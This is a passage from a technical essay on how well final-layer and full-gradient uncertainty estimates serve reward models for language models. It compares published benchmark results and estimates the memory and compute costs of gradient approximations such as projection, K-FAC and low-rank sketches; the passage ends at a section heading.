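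The exception provides little information about error bars, however. The final-layer model cannot reproduce a million random labels with a few thousand embedding entries, so it must treat nearly all their variation as noise. It scores badly only because the assumed noise is too small, and setting τ to the true value of 1 lowers F to 1.42. The full-gradient kernel does well because it can give almost every label its own independent fluctuation, which has the same effect as assuming more noise.

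Neither the exception nor the agreement elsewhere shows which kernel gives wider error bars to inputs whose predictions are less reliable. Even the link to cross-validation doesn't help when the labels contain no signal, because no model can predict a held-out label.

### Measurements on trained networks

To estimate the widths for large networks, Wilson and colleagues add random displacements to the trained weights and then train the linearised network until it fits the data again. This training shrinks the displacements that affect the training predictions and leaves the others. They repeat the procedure several times, usually ten, and use the spread of the predictions to estimate the width. With ten runs, the estimated standard deviation has a typical error of about 24%, which makes the ranking of inputs less reliable under both methods.

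This procedure doesn't give a final-layer width of zero everywhere, even though noiseless data could determine every final weight when there are more training examples than embedding entries. This is because trained embeddings hardly vary in most directions, and gradient descent makes little progress along those directions before it stops, so the stopping time acts much like λ.

The final-layer version had a lower negative log-likelihood than the full-gradient version on seven of nine UCI regression datasets, which cover problems such as predicting the strength of concrete. Most of the gaps were small compared with the variation between runs. The clearest was on the Song dataset, where the final-layer version scored 0.40 and the full-gradient version scored 0.65. The full-gradient version did better on Protein and Wine.

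Wilson and colleagues tuned the overall scale of each method's variance on validation data and split each dataset at random. This is a fair test of how the widths vary among familiar inputs, but it hides any difference in overall size. Their two-dimensional classification examples give some idea of it. To make the uncertainty visible in plots, they used prior standard deviations of 27 and 80 for the final-layer weights and 12 and 30 for the full gradient. The larger final-layer values fit the inequality between the two widths.

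The image experiments tested a problem closer to the one with reward models. Wilson and colleagues checked whether high variance in the predicted probability identified the network's mistakes and images from a different dataset. The scores below are AUROC values in percent. An AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen mistake or unfamiliar image gets a higher variance than a randomly chosen correctly classified image, so 50 is chance.

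| Network and training data | Mistakes, final layer | Mistakes, full gradient | Unfamiliar images, final layer | Unfamiliar images, full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 98.5 | 98.7 | 92.8 | 96.1 |
| LeNet, FashionMNIST | 88.1 | 87.9 | 88.7 | 94.6 |
| ResNet9, MNIST | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 98.1 |
| ResNet9, FashionMNIST | 91.9 | 92.1 | 96.5 | 97.7 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 92.2 | 90.6 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
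| ResNet50, SVHN | 91.5 | 91.0 | 90.4 | 92.2 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 82.6 | 77.0 | 83.8 | 79.2 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 81.1 | 81.3 | 77.3 | 79.6 |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that the differences are minimal and neither method wins consistently. For unfamiliar images, however, the full gradient leads on six of the eight tasks when variance is the score, although by only 0.02 points on CIFAR-10. It leads on seven when mutual information is the score. For finding the network's own mistakes, the final layer leads on five of the eight under either score. This is roughly what one would expect if the missing term matters mainly for inputs unlike the training data.

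Some of the gaps are large. For LeNet on FashionMNIST, the final-layer version misranked 11% of pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images and the full gradient misranked 5%, even though the final-layer version used 100 samples and the full gradient used 10. On CIFAR-100, the final-layer version did better by nearly as much. Eight tasks are too few to show which method is better, especially since the published scores don't include variation between runs and the two methods used different training settings.

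The comparison may also understate the full gradient's performance. Wilson and colleagues gave all weights the same prior variance, although ResNet50 normally contains normalisation layers. Antorán and colleagues showed that this combination makes the full-gradient width depend on the arbitrary scale of the earlier weights. Separate variances for each layer might have improved the full gradient's scores, but measuring any gain would require rerunning the experiments.

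The largest model Wilson and colleagues tested was GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which they fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Over five runs, the AUROC for identifying its mistakes was 84.2 ± 1.5 with the full gradient and 82.3 ± 2.5 with the final layer. They rightly call this no statistical difference, but five runs are too few to rule out a four-point advantage for the full gradient. The full-gradient version took 2.55 hours and 71 GB of memory, while the final-layer version took 0.26 hours and 21 GB. Wilson and colleagues did not test GPT-2 on unfamiliar text.

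The experiments support the claim that the embedding is usually a good guide to how familiar an input is. Similar scores don't establish Wilson and colleagues' stronger conclusion that uncertainty lies in how a network uses its features. The earlier weights could multiply every width by the same factor, and tuning the scale would hide their contribution.

### When different inputs share an embedding

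The embedding stops being a good guide if the network maps different inputs to nearly the same vector, a problem known as feature collapse.

Wilson and colleagues cite several studies of how training compresses a network's embeddings. In one, Ansuini and co-workers found that the activations of the final hidden layer lie near a surface whose dimension is at least ten times smaller than the number of units, and that networks with more compressed activations had higher test accuracy. Wilson and colleagues found that most singular values of the final features in their own trained networks were less than about a thousandth of the largest. The compression that helps a network predict may therefore make its embedding a worse measure of how familiar an input is.

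In the extreme case, all of a reward model's embeddings lie on a single line, and the position on the line is the reward r. The final-layer width is then

|r| / √(λ + Σ rᵢ²)

This width depends only on the predicted reward, so an ordinary response and a bizarre one with the same score get the same error bar. Subtracting a multiple of the width shrinks all positive rewards by the same factor, so pessimism doesn't change the ranking of those responses unless the multiple is large enough to make their rewards negative.

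Eschenhagen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 images and tested them on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The AUROC was 91.7 for an ordinary network, 93.6 with the last-layer Laplace approximation and 95.4 for a deep ensemble. Applying the approximation to each member of the ensemble raised it to 96.2. Final-layer uncertainty helped, but training several networks helped more, and the two gains partly add up. The ensemble members differ in their final weights as well as their representations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the representation.

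### Gaps between clusters of data

Error bars can also be too narrow in a gap between two groups of training inputs. In a network with ReLU units, each embedding entry changes linearly along a line between two inputs as long as no unit switches on or off, so the error bar at any point between them can't be wider than the wider of the two at the ends.

With the embedding (1, x), λ = 1 and 50 training examples at each of x = −10 and x = 10, the final-layer width is 0.14 at the training inputs but only 0.10 at x = 0, in the middle of the gap. Moving the two groups farther apart doesn't increase the width at x = 0. Using the full gradient doesn't automatically fix the problem, because its entries also change linearly with x unless a hidden unit switches on or off.

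The two widths behave differently if a unit switches on inside the gap. Consider the network

f(x) = a·relu(ux + b)

with trained weights a = 1, u = 1 and b = 0, and 50 examples at each of x = −1 and x = 1. At x = 0.1, the final-layer width is 0.014 and the full-gradient width is 0.74. The larger value is the more sensible one, because the data don't determine where the unit switches on. Setting u and b to 0.5 fits both groups equally well but raises the prediction at 0.1 from 0.1 to 0.55. That change is more than 30 times the final-layer width.

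With smooth activation functions, the embedding can curve across a gap in the data, and the final-layer width can grow there. Wilson and colleagues fitted a small network of this kind to a cubic curve, using no data near zero. Both error bars widened away from the data and covered the true curve, but only after the researchers had set the two scales by hand, giving the final-layer version ten times the prior variance of the other.

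### Conflicting results on regression

*Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* reaches the opposite conclusion from Wilson and colleagues, who found that the final layer did better than the full gradient on the Concrete and Energy regression problems. Its method extends a plain final-layer model with the part of the earlier layers' gradients that is predictable from the embedding. This lowered the negative log-likelihood on all five datasets tested. It fell from 3.39 to 3.10 on Concrete and from 0.92 to 0.75 on Energy, with standard errors of at most 0.06 over 20 runs.

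Tuning may explain the disagreement. Wilson and colleagues rescaled each method's variance on validation data, so final-layer error bars that were too narrow everywhere would not put that method at a disadvantage. Without this rescaling, a method can improve the likelihood by widening every error bar, even if it is no better at ranking inputs by uncertainty.

*Richer Bayesian Last Layers* also trained networks on red wines and tested whether higher uncertainty identified white wines. Adding gradient information raised the AUROC from 88 to 96. Rescaling alone can't explain this gain, because multiplying all widths by a constant doesn't change the AUROC. But the method still assigns the same width to inputs with the same embedding, so the improvement must come from a better prior over the final weights. A final-layer model with a well-chosen prior might achieve the same improvement without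 using gradients.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation searches for the best input to a function that takes many resources to evaluate, using a model's error bars to decide where to evaluate next. This restores the feedback loop, but it also involves searching a large space for high scores, as a policy does in training.

Kristiadi and colleagues tested the full-gradient width on two standard functions of two variables, Branin and Ackley, and on a search for a particular handwritten digit among all possible images of 784 pixels. Each search started from 20 random points. The networks matched or beat a tuned Gaussian process with a standard kernel on all three problems. In the image search, the Gaussian process did about as badly as random guessing, while the networks came close to the target within a few steps. A convolutional network, whose structure suits images, gave more consistent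 results than a fully connected one.

Kristiadi and colleagues attribute the success to the networks' more accurate predictions. They didn't run a version with only final-layer uncertainty, so their results show that the gradient width is good enough to guide a search, but not that it is better than the final-layer width, which takes less computation.

The method still fails in unbounded search spaces because the prediction and the width keep growing. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that classification is partly protected from this. The approximation that Eschenhagen and colleagues use for class probabilities divides the score by a factor that grows with the width. If the predicted score rises by 1 per step and the width by 0.5, the confidence of a two-class model levels off at about 96%.

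A policy trained on a reward model uses the score itself, which has no such ceiling. Subtracting the width times the radius b changes the slope from 1 to 1 − 0.5b, so the lower bound still rises without limit when b is below 2. Language models usually normalise the embedding before the final layer, which keeps rewards finite. But the policy can still move away from the data if the predicted reward rises faster than the penalty.

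### Training a representation for final-layer uncertainty

Instead of adding gradients, one can keep the final-layer formula and train the network to produce an embedding that suits it. Variational Bayesian last layers (VBLL), which Harrison and co-workers introduced in 2024, learn a normal distribution over the final weights. If it has mean w and covariance S, the expected squared error on a training example is

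(y − wᵀe(x))² + e(x)ᵀSe(x)

The second term is the squared width, so training the earlier layers on this loss adapts them to the uncertainty as well as to the labels. A further penalty keeps the weight distribution close to its prior, which prevents S from shrinking to zero. But the loss covers only training inputs, and nothing in it stops an unfamiliar input from being mapped to a familiar embedding.

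Distance-preserving methods address that problem. Spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP) limits how sharply each layer's output can change and ends in an approximate Gaussian process. Suppose a layer adds a correction r(z) to its input z, and r changes by at most c times the distance between two inputs. The layer's outputs are then at least 1 − c times as far apart as its inputs. If c is less than 1, two different inputs cannot map to the same point, but the guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With c = 0.5 and ten layers, distances can shrink by a factor of about 1,000.

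*Richer Bayesian Last Layers* compares both approaches with a plain final-layer model and with its own projected gradients. Lower values are better in the first two rows, and higher values are better in the remaining rows, which give AUROC scores.

| Test | Plain final layer | Projected gradients | VBLL | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete, negative log-likelihood | 3.39 | 3.10 | 3.19 | not tested |
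| Energy, negative log-likelihood | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.74 | not tested |
| Red against white wine | 88 | 96 | 95 | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 88 | 91 | not tested | 85 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 62 | 65 | not tested | 52 |

VBLL gives most of the benefit of the projected gradients without computing any gradient features. On the hardest version of the wheel bandit, its regret was 24, compared with 53 for NeuralLinear. Since that problem doesn't require a learned representation, the gain probably comes from a better estimate of how uncertain the final-layer weights are.

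SNGP's confidence matched its accuracy well on CIFAR-10, but it was worse than the plain final layer at detecting unfamiliar images, and on CIFAR-100 it barely beat chance. But all the image results in this comparison are weak. The last-layer Laplace approximation scored 55 at telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images here, and 91 in the experiments of Eschenhagen and colleagues. The gap must come from differences in the networks and in the scores used for detection. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey, gives top ratings for detecting unfamiliar inputs to related single-network methods that measure distance, such as DUQ and DDU, so SNGP's poor results here are not strong evidence against this kind of method.

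Wilson and colleagues tested eight methods on a toy classification problem. Only SNGP and the final-layer and full-gradient widths had variance that grew with distance from the data in both the raw scores and the probabilities. They computed the two widths for an ordinary trained network, whereas SNGP requires changes to the architecture and the training, a serious drawback for a reward model built on an existing language model. SNGP also preserves distances between the vectors that enter the network, and for text these distances can be a poor measure of difference in meaning. For example, adding the word "not" to an answer changes few of its input vectors but may reverse its meaning.

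## Computing gradient features for a large reward model

GPT-2, the largest network for which Wilson and colleagues computed a full-gradient width, has 124 million parameters, while many reward models have billions. The size of the precision matrix Z grows with the square of the number of weights, so using the exact matrix is infeasible for a large model. Zhu and Van Roy (2023), in *Scalable Neural Contextual Bandit for Recommender Systems*, wrote that the matrix inversion in algorithms like NeuralUCB is often intractable, and that industry had made little use of Neural Thompson Sampling because it required too much computation. Several approximations are feasible, but some make unfamiliar responses look familiar.

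Suppose a reward model has 7 billion parameters and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, and is trained on 100,000 examples. Suppose also that each number takes four bytes in a matrix and two bytes in a stored gradient.

### A gradient as large as the model

The final-layer matrix A has 4,096² entries and takes up 67 megabytes. Scoring a response already produces its embedding, and computing the final-layer width from that embedding takes about 17 million multiplications. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight per token, or 7 trillion for a 500-token text, so the width adds practically no computation.

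A single gradient feature takes 14 gigabytes to store, as much as the model itself. The training gradients together take 1.4 petabytes, and Z would take 196 exabytes.

Computing a new response's gradient also requires a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so scoring each response takes about three times as much computation as before. This is still practical. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) computed and compressed the gradients of 2.2 million training texts of up to 1,024 tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters. This took about 68 hours on one H200 GPU, or 0.11 seconds per text. At that speed, the 100,000 training examples would take three hours, and a million responses from a policy in training would take 31 hours.

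If the training examples are comparisons, each feature is the difference between two gradients and takes two backward passes instead of one. The difference has as many entries as a single gradient, so the memory figures stay the same.

### The inner-product form

The kernel form of the width is an exact alternative that avoids Z altogether. To derive it, let the training gradients be the columns of a matrix G. Then Z = λI + GGᵀ, and the inner products between training examples form the much smaller matrix K = GᵀG. Multiplying out gives

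(λI + GGᵀ)(I − G(K + λI)⁻¹Gᵀ) = λI + GGᵀ − G(λI + K)(K + λI)⁻¹Gᵀ = λI

so the second bracket, divided by λ, is the inverse of Z. Putting the new gradient g on both sides of it gives

width² = (gᵀg − kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k) / λ

where k = Gᵀg lists the inner products of g with the training gradients.

K has 100,000 rows and takes 40 gigabytes, regardless of the model's size. Filling it requires comparing 5 billion pairs of gradients, and each comparison takes 14 billion operations. A processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need about two days if the gradients reached it fast enough.

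The hard part is computing k, which changes with every response. This takes 100,000 inner products between vectors of 7 billion numbers, about 67 times as many operations as the response's own forward and backward passes. It also requires all the training gradients, which take 39 hours to read (1.4 petabytes at 10 gigabytes per second) or three hours to recompute. A batch of responses can share this work, but the gradients of 1,000 responses take up another 14 terabytes. In a much smaller case, Li and colleagues found that a method that recomputes the training gradients for each batch of queries took 20 hours to process 487 queries on GPT-2 with 233,000 training texts.

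One can also compute the inner products without building the gradients, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, explain. A layer's contribution is the similarity of its inputs z times the similarity of its output derivatives d, summed over all pairs of tokens:

Σₜ Σₛ (zₜᵀz′ₛ)(dₜᵀd′ₛ)

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and a text of 500 tokens, storing the z and d vectors takes a quarter as much space as storing the gradient. But the double sum runs over 250,000 pairs of tokens and needs about 120 times as many operations as comparing two gradients that are already built. Liu and colleagues' software estimates the resources each method needs for each layer and uses the one that needs fewer. With either method, each new response requires 100,000 comparisons.

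### Diagonal and Kronecker-factored matrices

The simplest approximation keeps only the diagonal of Z, as Zhou and colleagues did in their larger bandit experiments. The diagonal takes 28 gigabytes, and the program can discard each training gradient after adding its squared entries to the total. Scoring a response requires little computation beyond the backward pass.

Repeated data barely reduce the diagonal width when weights far outnumber examples, and here there are 70,000 weights per example. If all the training gradients were identical, with length 1 and equal entries, and λ were 1, the exact width would fall to 0.3% of its initial value, while the diagonal width would fall by less than 0.001%. Real gradients give a less extreme result because their entries are unequal.

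Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), described in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026), keeps some of the correlations within each layer. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the exact block of Z takes 1.1 petabytes. K-FAC replaces it with two matrices of 67 megabytes each, which hold the average outer products of the layer's inputs z and of its output gradients d. It multiplies these averages instead of averaging the product of the outer products, as if z and d were independent. It also ignores correlations between layers.

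As a result, K-FAC can treat a new combination of familiar parts as familiar. Suppose 60 training examples have the input z₁ and the output gradient d₁ at some layer, and 40 have z₂ and d₂. All four vectors have length 1, z₁ is orthogonal to z₂, and d₁ is orthogonal to d₂. With λ = 1, a response that combines z₁ with d₂ has an exact width of 1.00, because no training example has that combination. K-FAC counts it as 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24 examples and gives it a width of 0.20, close to the 0.16 it gives the most common training combination.

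A variant called EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but measures how much the training gradients vary along each one. In the example, this restores the exact widths, 1.00 for the new combination and 0.13 for the common one. In a real network, the true principal directions usually differ from K-FAC's, and EK-FAC leaves out correlations between its directions and between layers.

For a typical 7-billion-parameter model, with 32 blocks of seven weight matrices each, EK-FAC needs about 70 gigabytes to store the directions and 26 to store the variances. Scoring a response requires rotating its gradient into these directions, which takes roughly as many operations as the forward and backward passes combined. Wilson and colleagues say that K-FAC and diagonal approximations worsen the performance of Laplace error bars, and they developed their sampling method partly to avoid these approximations.

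### Random projection

Another approach multiplies each gradient by a random matrix P with m rows, which shortens it to m numbers, and computes the precision matrix from the shortened gradients. With m = 8,192, a projected gradient takes 16 kilobytes, all the training gradients take 1.6 gigabytes, and the precision matrix takes 268 megabytes.

Most of this work comes from data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's output. Its main tool, the influence function, multiplies the gradient of a new text by the inverse of a matrix like Z and then by the gradient of a training text. TRAK, an early method, flattens each gradient into one long vector and projects it with one random matrix. To project a gradient over 7 billion weights to 8,192 dimensions, that matrix would need 57 trillion entries. LoGra, by Choe and co-workers, projects the two sides of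 each layer's gradient separately. To reduce a 4,096 by 4,096 gradient to 32 by 32, it needs two matrices with 131,072 entries each, while a single matrix for the flattened gradient would need 17 billion. LoGra can project the vectors z and d before multiplying the results together, so it never builds the full gradient.

The usual justification for random projection is the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, under which the projection roughly preserves the distances between a fixed set of points. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, point out that preserving distances isn't enough for influence functions, because influence depends on the inverse of a matrix that the projection has changed. The width of the confidence bound depends on the same inverse, so the lemma isn't enough to justify projection there either.

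### When the data fill every direction

The gradients of a model with 7 billion weights have 7 billion dimensions, and 100,000 training gradients span at most 100,000 of them. A new gradient orthogonal to that span keeps its full initial uncertainty. Projection reduces the space to 8,192 dimensions, which the training gradients can span completely. If they do, even an unfamiliar response has a projected gradient that lies within their span.

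The size of this effect depends on the effective dimension,

d = Σ μᵢ/(μᵢ + λ)

where the μᵢ are the eigenvalues of the summed outer products of the training gradients. A direction counts as almost 1 if its eigenvalue is far above λ and as almost 0 if it is far below. (The effective dimension in the NeuralUCB regret bound uses logarithms instead.) Now take a response whose gradient is at right angles to every training gradient. With a Gaussian random projection, the expected share of its squared width that survives is

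1 − d/m

where d is the effective dimension after projection. On average, projection doesn't increase the effective dimension, so the loss is at most about d/m with d measured on the original gradients.

Two extreme cases show how much projection to 8,192 dimensions can change the error bars, with λ = 1 and gradients of length 1. In the first, the 100,000 training gradients lie along only 100 directions, with 1,000 examples in each. The exact widths are 0.03 for a training example and 1.00 for the unfamiliar response, and the projected widths are almost the same, at 0.03 and 0.99. In the second, all 100,000 gradients are at right angles to one another. The exact widths are 0.71 and 1.00, but projection shrinks them to 0.27 and 0.29. Both error bars are then far too narrow, and they barely distinguish the unfamiliar response from a training example.

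Hu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for influence scores. Without λ, projection can preserve the scores only if m is at least the rank of the training gradients, which is usually close to the number of examples. With λ, the required m is proportional to the effective dimension, which can be much smaller. In their tests, m had to be 10 to 100 times the effective dimension to come close to the best attainable results. At that ratio, an effective dimension of 1,000 would require 10,000 to 100,000 projected dimensions. They used small image models and 5,000 training examples, so the ratio could differ for a language model.

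Raising λ lowers the effective dimension but does not solve the problem. With λ = 100 in the second case above, the projection would preserve 89% of the unfamiliar response's squared width, but the exact widths of that response and a training example would then differ by only 0.5%, too little to distinguish them. Hu and colleagues found the same conflict in data attribution, where the λ that minimises projection error is often not the one that gives the most useful scores.

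Measurements on a real language model suggest that the problem is serious. Li and colleagues examined the projected gradients of 100,000 training texts for OLMo-3-7B. In the feed-forward layers, where each weight matrix had 2,752 projected dimensions, the top 10% of directions accounted for 36% of the gradients' total squared length and the top half for 72%. The average eigenvalue in the bottom half was therefore 56% of the overall average. For LoGra, Li and colleagues set λ to 10% of the overall average, so even the bottom half's average eigenvalue was more than five times λ.

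If the eigenvalues were equal within each reported band, the effective dimension would be 88% of the projected size. An unfamiliar gradient would then keep about 12% of its squared width. At equal gradient length, its width would be only about 16% larger than that of a typical training text. The gap would be larger if the eigenvalues varied within the bands. The measured gradients are of a language-modelling loss, and nobody seems to have published the same measurement for a reward model.

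More projected dimensions would help. LoGra's projection of OLMo-3-7B produces about 400,000 numbers per text over all layers, but attribution methods use a separate precision matrix for each layer, so the training data can cover every dimension within a layer. Treating the 400,000 numbers as one vector would prevent this, because the effective dimension can't exceed the number of training examples. With 100,000 examples, an unfamiliar gradient would keep at least 75% of its squared width, or 87% of its width. The full precision matrix would take 640 GB, but the inner-product form would need only 40 GB for K and 80 GB for the projected training gradients, which would fit on two H200 GPUs along with the model.

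The 75% figure assumes a Gaussian projection, and LoGra's two-sided projection is less reliable at the same size. Under Hu and colleagues' bounds, halving the error takes four times as many dimensions with an ordinary random projection and 16 times as many with a two-sided one.

### Gradients for fewer weights

Many developers fine-tune a model with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze each large weight matrix and add the product of two thin ones. With a rank of 8 on every matrix, the example model has about 20 million adapter weights. One gradient takes 40 megabytes, and all 100,000 take 4 terabytes. The precision matrix would take 1.6 petabytes, so the method still needs the inner-product form or a projection. The backward pass still runs through the layers but skips the gradients of the frozen weights, which saves about half of its operations.

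If the developers trained only the adapters, these gradients cover every trained weight. The width then leaves out any uncertainty about the pretrained representation that the adapters can't express. Adapter gradients also resemble a random projection of the full gradient. An adapter compresses a layer's 4,096 inputs to 8 numbers with a matrix that starts out random, then expands them with a second matrix. At the start of training, the gradient for the second matrix is exactly the gradient for the full weight matrix with its input side compressed by the random first matrix. So two responses that differ only in what this compression removes have the same adapter gradient at that layer.

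One can also use the gradients of only a few layers. The top block of the example model has about 200 million weights, and a backward pass through it alone adds about 6% to the compute needed for scoring. But two responses that produce identical inputs to the block get the same gradient there and therefore the same width. The final-layer width has the same weakness when two responses produce identical inputs to the final layer.

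### Low-rank sketches and small batches

A low-rank sketch leaves each new gradient at full length but stores only the r strongest directions of the training data. If vᵢ are these directions and μᵢ their eigenvalues, the width becomes

width² = (gᵀg − Σ (vᵢᵀg)²·μᵢ/(μᵢ + λ)) / λ

Each direction takes 14 gigabytes, so 100 take 1.4 terabytes. Once they are in memory, scoring a response takes one backward pass and 100 inner products.

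The error goes in the opposite direction from that of random projection. The sketch leaves out some of the training data, so its width is never smaller than the exact one, and it doesn't understate the uncertainty of an unfamiliar response. However, responses similar to less common training examples also look unfamiliar. OLMo-3-7B's flat spectrum suggests that 100 directions would leave out much of the data.

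Li and colleagues use a sketch of this kind within a projected space, where it takes far less memory. With 256 directions per weight matrix, they could use up to 176,128 projected dimensions for a matrix in OLMo-3-7B. However, they also store each layer's projected gradient as a single outer product, which kept only 31% to 39% of the gradient's squared length when they measured it on OLMo-3-7B. Losing the rest matters less for finding influential texts than it would for a precision matrix.

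Tatzel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) found in *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning* that estimating the precision matrix from a small sample of the training data and scaling it up makes error bars too narrow in the directions that appear best covered. In their test on batches of 512 images from an image classifier's training set, each batch overstated the curvature along its strongest directions roughly tenfold compared with the full dataset. If λ is small, that would make an error bar in those directions about a third of its proper width.

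A direction ranks among the strongest in a batch partly by chance. In the reward-model example, scaling 512 examples up to 100,000 counts each one 195 times. If one sampled example is the only one in the whole dataset that covers a certain direction, the estimated width there, with λ = 1, is 0.07 instead of 0.71. Tatzel and colleagues developed corrections for this bias. They call a Laplace approximation on all the data essentially infeasible for language models because their training sets are enormous. Preference datasets, however, are small enough for several passes.

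### Sampling from the posterior

Wilson and colleagues' sampling method also avoids the matrix by estimating the width from the spread among repeatedly perturbed and retrained copies of the linearised network.

For the example model, each sample is a vector of 7 billion numbers and takes 14 gigabytes, so ten samples take 140 gigabytes. Scoring a response requires computing its gradient and taking the inner product with each sample. Drawing the samples takes the most time, because each requires its own training run. GPT-2 took 2.55 hours on an H100 GPU. If that time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 7 billion weights would take about six days on the same data.

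The errors here are mainly random. Using 200 samples instead of ten would reduce the typical error in the width from 24% to 5%, but storing them would take 2.8 terabytes. Stopping training early also makes the width too large in directions that the linearised network has not finished fitting. Unlike random projection, the method does not systematically make unfamiliar responses look familiar. But it uses the same ten samples for every response, so the errors do not average out over a run. A policy that tries millions of responses may find some whose gradients are nearly at right angles to all ten samples, and these would get a width close to zero.

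### What data attribution has computed

Work on data attribution shows that computing gradients for very large models is feasible. In the table, LoRIF is Li and colleagues' method and EOGP is Heo and colleagues'. The projected size is for one weight matrix, which for LoGra and LoRIF is the largest in the model.

| Method | Model | Projected size | Hardware | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
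| LoGra | OLMo-3-7B | 2,752 | one H200 | 0.11 |
| LoRIF | OLMo-3-7B | 176,128 | one H200 | 0.12 |
| LoGra | Apertus-70B | 1,344 | two H200s | 0.17 |
| LoRIF | Apertus-70B | 86,016 | two H200s | 0.19 |
| EOGP | OLMo 2 32B | about 2,048 | one B200 | 0.25 |

The Apertus runs covered 3.8 million texts of up to 512 tokens and took 180 to 200 hours. Once the compressed gradients are on disk, comparing texts is fast. LoRIF compared 1,000 new texts with all 2.2 million OLMo training texts in 36 seconds at the smallest setting for which both speed and storage were reported, and in 470 seconds at the largest.

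Storage is usually the main constraint. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adopts LoGra's projection for Llama-3.1-8B because computing and storing a gradient for every training example took the most resources. Heo and colleagues reduce a gradient of the 32-billion-parameter model from 62.4 gigabytes to 116 kilobytes. They project it onto EK-FAC's strongest directions, then onto the principal directions of the training gradients within that space, and store only the sign of each number and one scale per weight matrix. The second projection also needs about 1 gigabyte of shared data for each weight matrix.

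Liu and colleagues ran three attribution methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters with four H200s, but on only 512 training texts. As Heo and colleagues describe it, LESS, which selects data for fine-tuning, compares projected gradients directly, without a precision matrix.

### Why tracing influence is an easier task

None of this shows that the same compressed gradients give good error bars. Split a new gradient into a part g₁ that is a combination of training gradients and a part g₂ at right angles to all of them. Its influence score with a training gradient t is

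gᵀZ⁻¹t = g₁ᵀZ⁻¹t

while its squared width is

gᵀZ⁻¹g = g₁ᵀZ⁻¹g₁ + |g₂|²/λ

As Hu and colleagues note, g₂ has no effect on the exact influence. A method can therefore discard g₂ completely and still trace influence perfectly. But g₂ is what makes a response unfamiliar, and it accounts for most of the width for the most unfamiliar responses.

Heo and colleagues' compression comes close to doing this. They prove that, for a fixed number of dimensions, the best linear compression for influence keeps the principal directions of the training gradients after rescaling by the curvature, which are the directions in which the model has the most data. A width computed from the compressed gradients alone would be zero for a response that differed from the training data only in the discarded directions. Adding back the length of the discarded part, as the low-rank sketch does, would prevent this.

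Hu and colleagues bound the error that g₂ causes in projected influence scores, but only for a new gradient paired with a training gradient. The width pairs the new gradient with itself, and their bounds don't cover that case when g₂ is not zero.

The usual tests of attribution also don't measure the overall size of the scores. For GPT-2, Li and colleagues retrained the model without each of 50 training texts in turn and checked whether the scores correctly ranked the effects on each new text. The average rank correlation was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGra. Multiplying all the scores for one new text by ten would not change this result. But error bars have to be comparable across responses, because a policy chooses between responses.

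For large models, the reference used to check an approximation is itself approximate. Heo and colleagues judge their method on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters by its agreement with EK-FAC, because retraining would take too much compute. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) measures projection error on GPT-2 by comparing scores computed with up to 2,304 dimensions per layer against scores computed with 4,096, since the authors could not compute the scores without projection. This comparison can't show whether 4,096 dimensions are enough.

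For a reward model, one could check the projection by computing exact widths with a few thousand training examples. The gradients of 2,000 examples take 28 terabytes, which fits on a large disk array. The test set should include responses from a heavily optimised policy, since these are the most likely to have a large g₂. This check would show how much the approximation loses, but not whether the exact width predicts the reward model's errors.

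### Costs compared

The memory figures are for the case with 7 billion parameters and 100,000 training examples, and exclude the model itself. "Backward pass" means the extra pass for each new response, which takes about twice as many operations as scoring the response.

| Method | Memory | Added cost per scored response | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 67 MB | almost none | uncertainty about all earlier weights |
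| Exact Z | 196 EB | not feasible | nothing |
| Exact inner products | 40 GB plus 1.4 PB of gradients | backward pass and 100,000 full-length inner products | nothing |
| Diagonal | 28 GB | backward pass | all correlations between weights |
| EK-FAC | about 100 GB | backward pass, then about as much as both passes again | correlations between layers and some within them |
| Projection to 8,192 dimensions | 268 MB | backward pass and projection | much of the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar, if the effective dimension is high |
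| Projection to 400,000 dimensions, with inner products | 120 GB | backward pass, projection and 100,000 short inner products | up to about a quarter of an unfamiliar response's squared width |
| Rank-8 adapters, with inner products | 40 GB plus 4 TB of gradients | about half a backward pass and 100,000 inner products | uncertainty about the frozen weights |
| Top block only, with inner products | 40 GB plus 40 TB of gradients | about 6% of a forward pass and 100,000 inner products | uncertainty about all lower blocks |
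| Sketch with 100 directions | 1.4 TB | backward pass and 100 inner products | the less common training data, so widths come out too large |
| Ten posterior samples | 140 GB | backward pass and ten inner products | precision, with a typical error of 24% |

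## Evidence from reward models trained on preferences

Most published error bars for language-model reward models don't use the full gradient. Some vary only the final-layer weights, others also vary low-rank adapters inside the network, and a few come from training several separate networks. The relevant difference is in which weights the error bar allows to vary, since a method can fine-tune every weight and still compute its error bar for the final layer alone.

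### Final-layer widths during policy training

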